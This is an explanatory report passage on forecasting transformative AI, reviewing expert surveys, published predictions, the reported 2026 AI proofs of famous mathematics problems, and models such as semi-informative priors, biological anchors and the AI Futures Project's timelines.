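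Muehlhauser's remark about social and commercial effects has the best support. Arb sorted predictions into those about technology alone and those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one group's results from the total gives the results for the other. Asimov was right on 73% of his predictions about technology alone and 32% of the others, Clarke on 51% and 40%, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%. All three did better on technology alone, although predictions about society may also be vaguer and harder to mark as right.

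A forecaster can be right about a technology and still be wrong about how people will use it. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. Asimov expected large solar power stations in deserts and a worldwide campaign for birth control. *Scientific American* attributes the delay in solar power stations to economic and political obstacles, and the failure of the birth control campaign to continuing opposition to contraception.

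All of these hit rates leave out developments the forecasters never mentioned. A reader of Muehlhauser's post thought it worse to miss home computers, the web or antibiotics altogether than to predict something that then happened to a lesser extent. Kott and Perconti agree that omissions matter as much as false predictions, since an army can be surprised by a weapon nobody forecast, but they did not count omissions. In 1983 the physicist Gerard O'Neill listed the industries in which the United States had to compete to keep its economic lead. The list included robotics, genetic engineering, magnetic flight and family aircraft, but not software.

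## What AI researchers have predicted

Many of the futurists made predictions about fields they did not work in, whereas AI researchers know the technology first-hand. A more elaborate forecast of transformative AI has to improve on the researchers' opinions, which they have given in predictions they individually chose to publish and in answers to surveys.

### Published predictions since 1950

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive abilities.

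To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each one into a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance of AI if they gave one, and the median answer if the source was a poll. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

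The predicted dates for AI in Armstrong and Sotala's collection varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. They counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The two groups were similar, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions placing AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate fell within five years of the person's expected death.

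AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts, which regularly surveys AI researchers, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently instead used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which 62 entries were "expert authority". Kurzweil and four others were in both groups because they had cited reasons on one occasion and relied on intuition on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by type of predictor.

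| Group | Placed AI 10–25 years ahead | Placed AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although each contains few predictions. People who worked specifically on AGI made predictions much like those of futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. One likely reason is that people who expect AGI soon are more inclined to work on it.

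The claim that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away is only partly true. Armstrong saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else", but nearly two-thirds of all predictions fell outside that range. Critics often suggest that a twenty-year forecast makes a researcher's work sound relevant without any risk of being proved wrong during their career. A more innocent explanation is that someone who expects AI in a hundred years has little reason to publish a prediction.

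An early poll supports this explanation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that in 1972 Donald Michie asked people attending a lecture series in London about human-level machine intelligence, and most said it would take 50 years or more. They were right at least that no machine would meet the standard by 2022. Under Armstrong's rule for polls, however, all of Michie's respondents together would count as one prediction, the same as one person's forecast.

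AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* argues that if predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but the whole set could still be informative about the range of plausible dates. It also notes that, apart from the very oldest, old and new predictions have similar distributions. This is weak evidence that predictors paid little attention to new developments.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses case studies to argue that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Famous predictions are a poor sample for judging overconfidence, because bold predictions are more likely to become famous than hedged ones.

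### How the surveys work

A survey avoids part of this problem because the organisers decide whom to ask. Early surveys were small, and their results depended heavily on who was asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom with 170 responses, over 40% of them from groups connected with AGI conferences. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. Toby Walsh later surveyed two groups of AI and robotics specialists, whose medians were 2065 and 2061, and 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing AI, whose median was 2039.

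AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, inviting people by publication record. The first two rounds went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.

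Researchers ask about dates in two ways. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others are given fixed numbers of years and estimate the probability for each. Grace and colleagues found that people tend to give later dates when they have to supply the probabilities, although someone with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for the same definition.

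In both forms each person supplies three points, and the organisers fit a gamma distribution to them to produce a full forecast. This is a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that determine how soon and how gradually it climbs. The organisers then average everyone's curves year by year. If three people give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040, the combined forecast for 2040 is 45%. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combined 1,714 answers in this way.

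Grace and colleagues report a combined 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, but the average doesn't show how opinion was divided. Most researchers may have thought HLMI by then was unlikely but possible, or a tenth of them may have been almost sure of it while the rest dismissed it.

The choice between median and mean matters too. At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people when a single system would be able to do 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because a few people gave enormous numbers. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer that the researchers interpreted as "never". A curve that always climbs to 100% can't represent those answers.

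### Two questions and two dates

In the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents answered the HLMI question and others answered the question about every occupation, which the surveys call the full automation of labour. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
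| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

Different people answer the two questions, but both groups come from the same pool of researchers, and a gap this large in four successive rounds can't be an accident of who answered which question. The wording must change the answer. A researcher asked about "every task" may imagine a very capable program, while one asked about "every occupation" may imagine nurses and plumbers. Neither picture has to come from a worked-out theory of how AI will develop, and many respondents probably had no firm date in mind before they were asked.

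Averaging the two dates wouldn't produce a reliable one, because there is no reason to think that the errors are equal and opposite.

Changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, because the organisers keep the wording nearly the same. Between 2022 and December 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier. Researchers came to expect faster progress, even if the dates themselves are unreliable. Some of the shift from 2022 to 2023 could reflect the survey's expansion from two venues to six, but the HLMI date moved another five years earlier in the next round.

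The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier all three times, although the first move was only a year or two. In 2016 researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, and eight years later they thought it was 18 years away. If forecasters are using all the available evidence, their next revision should be about as likely to go later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction are a mild warning about the forecasts. They suggest that the 2016 respondents underestimated the pace of progress. They don't show that 2042 is right, because people can just as easily overreact to a few exciting years.

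Forecasts of AGI may be impossible to score even in hindsight, because researchers disagree about whether it already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% of all respondents thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and a news site ran it, so the percentages are rough.

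### The mathematics milestone

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, some of which are easier to check. In the 2023 round, researchers expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem "such as a Millennium Prize problem", according to VentureBeat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast for the open problem was later in the December 2024 round, at about 2054.

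The last date doesn't fit the same survey's forecast for HLMI. Some people solve hard mathematical problems for a living, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to solve them too. Yet researchers expected HLMI in 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve such a problem. The most likely explanation is again that a concrete example made the goal seem further away.

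On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved this problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. According to the proof, it can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. OpenAI says about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce the 165-page written proof.

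OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but said its importance still depended on further scrutiny. Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person has to check that this statement correctly states the original problem.

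Outside scrutiny has so far been favourable but incomplete. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

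Official recognition is years away at best. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium problems in 2000, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize.

The case that AI has reached the milestone no longer depends on that one proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and found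 every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

These proofs, too, have not been fully checked. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the real problems, and that the new Navier–Stokes proof relies on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% confident in the Riemann proof.

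Another OpenAI claim shows why it matters whether the statement proved matches the official problem. The company said in October that it had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, declared itself satisfied on 10 November. In his post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes.

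The survey asked about long-standing problems and gave the Millennium problems only as an example, so one sound proof of sufficient importance would meet the milestone. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. So AI very likely reached this milestone about 28 years before the median date researchers had given less than two years earlier. Someone could object that people directed the work. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis himself, though he says Claude then "far outpaced" him.

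How wrong this forecast was depends on how likely the researchers thought an early solution was. A median of 2054 means a 50% chance of a solution before then, but doesn't show how much of that 50% fell before 2027. Since it was spread over thirty years, probably only a few percent did. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. If the proofs stand, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

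This miss is limited evidence about researchers' other forecasts, for two reasons. First, in 2026, a milestone with a median date of 2045 or 2054 may have arrived early, but it can't yet be late. Counting the milestones AI has already passed will therefore make the surveys look too cautious, even if as many of the remaining ones eventually arrive late. A fair assessment would have to include the milestones that come due over the next two decades. Second, the finding that researchers were too slow on other measures too comes from Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

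The second limit is that the 28-year error was on mathematics, so it doesn't mean that the HLMI date is also decades too late. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that people predict progress fairly well when it needs steady work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann Hypothesis, whose age they took as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close. Surprises may be common in mathematics, and it is also an area where software can check the answers. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest math problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

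### How much weight researchers' dates deserve

Researchers know which methods have worked and which have stalled, and they are less likely than newspaper readers to mistake a staged demonstration for a general ability. In Walsh's survey, the specialists gave dates more than twenty years later than the readers of the poker article did, so their knowledge, or at least their professional culture, affected their answers. It isn't clear that it improved them. By December 2024, the researchers' median in the AI Impacts series had fallen to 2042, close to the 2039 that the readers in Walsh's survey had chosen years before.

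Knowing a technology is also different from knowing when it will reach a given level. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on expert performance and found that experts do best on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and on which they get quick feedback. Predicting human-level AI is a one-off task, and most people who attempt it never find out how accurate they were. AI researchers get weekly feedback on whether their experiments worked, but this gives them practice at running experiments rather than at forecasting human-level AI.

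Survey respondents are volunteers filling in an online questionnaire, and nothing requires them to look up base rates or build a model before they answer. By contrast, the reports that Karnofsky cites took thousands of hours. Changes in a question's wording can shift survey answers by decades, which suggests that many of them are first impressions, since someone who had worked through the problem would be harder to sway.

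Averaging the answers of a thousand people partly cancels out errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't correct an error they share. The error in the mathematics forecast was probably shared, since Todd could name few people who had foreseen the result. Another remedy is to ask the same experts repeatedly and score their forecasts, as standing panels do.

The remaining objection is that the researchers who responded may not represent those who were invited. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that only 15% of those invited had responded, and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern for the groups they could compare, but researchers with the same job and seniority can hold opposite views on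 AI, and those with stronger views may be more likely to respond.

Some indirect evidence suggests that low response rates do not greatly distort the dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people in person at conferences, and 40% of those who gave an email address completed the survey. Their respondents' median forecast for a system that can do 99% of human tasks was 50 years, or 2068, close to the 2061 that the 2016 survey gave for HLMI. However, the two surveys used different definitions, and Gruetzemacher's sample included people at a conference on human-level AI, who gave earlier dates than the rest.

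The latest survey probably has the opposite bias. Its organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Those researchers see new systems months before anyone else. They may also expect faster progress for the same reason AGI researchers always have, which is that people who believe in a goal choose to work on it. Including more of them would make the survey better informed but less neutral, and there is no obvious way to correct for one effect without the other.

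Researchers' knowledge may be more useful for answering narrower questions than for predicting the date itself. Armstrong and Sotala cite research in which experts stated the criteria they used, and a simple formula based on those criteria predicted better than the experts did. For AI, this would mean asking researchers how much computing power a human-level system might need or which abilities are still missing, then calculating the date from their answers.

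## Calculating a date from base rates and computing power

Unlike a survey, a model calculates a date for transformative AI from stated assumptions. Two of the best-known models came from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021. Enough time has passed to compare some of their inputs with measurements, but not to check the dates they forecast.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He works out what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

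Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who has seen N sunrises in a row, and knows nothing else, should give the next one a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson applies this rule to AI research, counting each year without AGI as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

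This rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year probability, *p*.

If *p* is 1/300, the forecaster begins as if they had already watched 300 attempts and seen one succeed. After 70 more failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance that the next 20 years all fail is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves 369/389, so the chance of at least one success is 20/389, or about 5%. For *n* failures so far and *m* years to come, the formula is:

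chance of success = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The next table uses 70 failures, for 1956 to 2026, and looks 20 years ahead.

| Chance given to the first year (*p*) | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 22% |
| 1/50 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 2% |
| 1/3000 | 0.6% |

A forecaster who starts with a low *p* learns little from the failures. If *p* is 1/1000, seventy failed years lower the yearly chance only to 1/1070. The lack of success so far therefore can't be the main reason for thinking AGI very unlikely in the next two decades. Davidson calculates that a forecaster who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

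The forecast depends almost entirely on *p*, which Davidson chooses by comparing AGI with four kinds of event. The most relevant, in his view, are ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he assumes a lower chance of success, 25% in a century, which corresponds to a *p* of about 1/300. A more optimistic reading of the same history gives 1/50.

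His second comparison checks this optimism. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and if each had a high chance of success per year, the world should expect several of them every decade. Davidson doesn't expect that, so he caps *p* at about 1/100. His third comparison is with past developments that transformed work and society. He counts about two and, after allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, gets an upper limit of 1/130. His last comparison is with famous mathematical conjectures, which each have roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He has the best data on the conjectures but considers them the least like AGI.

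Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300.

The other settings, such as the start date, matter less. Counting failures from 5000 BC instead of 1956, because people were arguably already trying to automate their work then, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 3%. The drop is small because Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it. Technology advanced far more slowly in antiquity, so all the time before 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years. If every year counted equally, the chance would fall to 0.2%.

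Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work AI researchers have done, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems, the chance rises to 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so a few years contain many trials. Davidson set the weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced his final estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

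Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, so a year in which a program learns to write software counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission could just as well make them too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are like repeated tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. Research is not much like that, since each project builds on earlier ones. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI requires several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his simple model's, because they include no information about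 how many steps remain.

The method is most useful as a starting point. It shows that a forecaster can assign a 5 or 10% chance to transformative AI within twenty years without being especially confident in current AI, but must rely on something more specific to assign 50%.

### Biological anchors

The more specific evidence has usually been computing power. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), also for Open Philanthropy, estimates when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Cotra focuses on computation because many methods behind modern AI existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them work well. Computation also has a natural unit, the single arithmetic operation, which ideas lack.

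Epoch AI has a separate guide to this report, which runs to over 200 pages. The first step is to estimate how many operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had done it, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" a brain. The question has several reasonable answers, and she gave each one a weight. (In the table, 1e28 means a 1 followed by 28 zeros.)

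| Anchor | What the training is assumed to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
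| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the processing power of a nematode worm. The neural network anchors work differently. They multiply the brain's operations per second by the number of seconds of experience the system would need in training. That number depends on the size of the network and on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A true-or-false question gives an answer in seconds, but a business strategy might take years to judge. Cotra considered this length the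 largest uncertainty in the report. (It is a feature of training and differs from the time horizon of a finished system.)

The second step is to project how much computation a developer could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

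In the last step, the model takes each year and adds up, across all the anchors, the probability that a developer can afford the required computing power. This gave an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A simpler calculation shows how the computing requirement and the growth rate interact. Suppose the largest training run uses 5e26 operations and that figure grows fivefold every year. The number of years to reach a target is the logarithm of the target divided by 5e26, divided by the logarithm of 5. A requirement of 1e30 operations is 2,000 times the current figure and would take 4.7 years to reach. A requirement of 1e33 is two million times the current figure and would take 9.0 years. An error of a factor of a thousand in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about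 four years.

This holds only while the growth lasts. If developers reached their spending limit and algorithms stopped improving, growth would come from cheaper chips alone. At Cotra's rate, another thousandfold increase would then take 25 years, and if chips also stopped improving, that increase would never come. So the date depends heavily on the guess about the requirement unless transformative AI arrives during the boom in computing.

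### Comparing the inputs with measurements

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from early 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with later data. It relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who used growth rates measured by Epoch AI. Cotra came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, so she anticipated much of the boom in data centres. Her forecast for algorithms was much worse. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

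"Effective compute" is the available computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it includes both kinds of growth. Astral Codex Ten puts its expected growth at 3.6 times a year and its measured growth at 10.7 times. The gap may be even larger from 2025 on, because Cotra's assumptions for those years (1.4 for spending and about 1.3 each for prices and algorithms) multiply to only 2.4.

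Cotra's estimate for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt leading image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the last one needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that progress is easier on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error, measured in logarithms, and the rest comes from the task the paper measured. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones where the simple improvements have already been made.

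She had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model and expected many readers to change the number. Her openness made the error easy to find but did not make the published dates more accurate.

The strange-looking anchors mattered less, although most of the early criticism was about them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the dates barely change if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the problem when he argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. His main example was the assumption that chips would keep improving, but he also noted how thin the evidence on algorithms was. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He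 also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the approach. He expected a new paradigm to make estimates based on 2020 methods irrelevant, and no shift of that size has happened so far. But he also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would work hard to find something quicker. Transformative AI could therefore arrive early through existing methods or through a new one, and Cotra's model covered only the first possibility.

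Cotra revised her own view before most of these measurements were available. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought training with short horizons might be enough, and had been surprised by progress. Lowering the bar changed what she was forecasting, so part of the ten-year shift in her median doesn't reflect new evidence about AI.

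Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's headline date wrong by about twenty years. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so that figure compares Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts. The measurements show that one input to the forecast was badly off, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily give the right date.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, regardless of what AI systems can do. But if AI takes over part of AI research, algorithms should improve faster, producing better AI, which then takes over more of the research. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson built this loop into a model of economic growth.

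His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, that increase would take about seven years. According to Astral Codex Ten, it takes about three years in his model because AI contributes more and more to research along the way, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Including AI's contribution to research moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

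The tasks that still need people limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does half the work of a research project instantly and people do the other half at the old pace, the project finishes only twice as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes it ten times as fast. A small difference in the share that still needs people can therefore greatly change the speed of research, and nobody can measure that share precisely.

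In Crox's update of Davidson's model, for example, Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's numbers, but most of the remaining shift came from Crox's estimate that systems from 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He considered anything from 1 to 10% possible and found the number hard to ground in data.

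### The AI 2027 model and titotal's criticism

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has the most closely watched current models. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated the growth of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Another estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks and added guessed delays for everything the benchmark left out. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

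In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model. It mainly criticized the accelerating version of the time-horizon curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date, so it reaches any finite goal before then. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 50 months.

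The choice of curve can therefore affect the forecast date more than the data do. With steady five-month doublings, a goal ten doublings away takes 50 months and one twenty doublings away takes 100. With the accelerating curve, they take 33 and 44 months. On that curve, if today's time horizon were a thousand times shorter, or about ten doublings, the goal would be reached only eleven months later. Titotal argued that the curve had little justification and fitted METR's past measurements poorly, but did not offer a rival date.

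Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. He defended the idea of an accelerating curve, arguing that a system able to do very long tasks may need few new skills to do even longer ones. In July 2025 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections.

His defence is plausible, since a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. But it gives no reason to choose 10% over some other rate, and the dates depend heavily on that rate. The authors have since moved closer to titotal's position. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list the disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. They add that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would.

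### The 2026 revisions

The project replaced its first model with a new one, and in 2026 began to revise its forecasts roughly every quarter. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

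By August the authors had two alternatives to the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. They assume that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

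The simple version of the model makes it easy to vary one guess at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The date depends heavily on the present uplift and hardly at all on the uplift needed. The present uplift is surprisingly uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, the average answer was 4. The doubling time is almost as uncertain. The estimate starts from a rise in Anthropic's surveys from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the lower number is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool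 and the higher one is a geometric mean. To allow for some of this difference, the estimate uses a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters.

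The authors also adjust the model's results. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his own median was 2030, and said in August that 2030 now looked more accurate.

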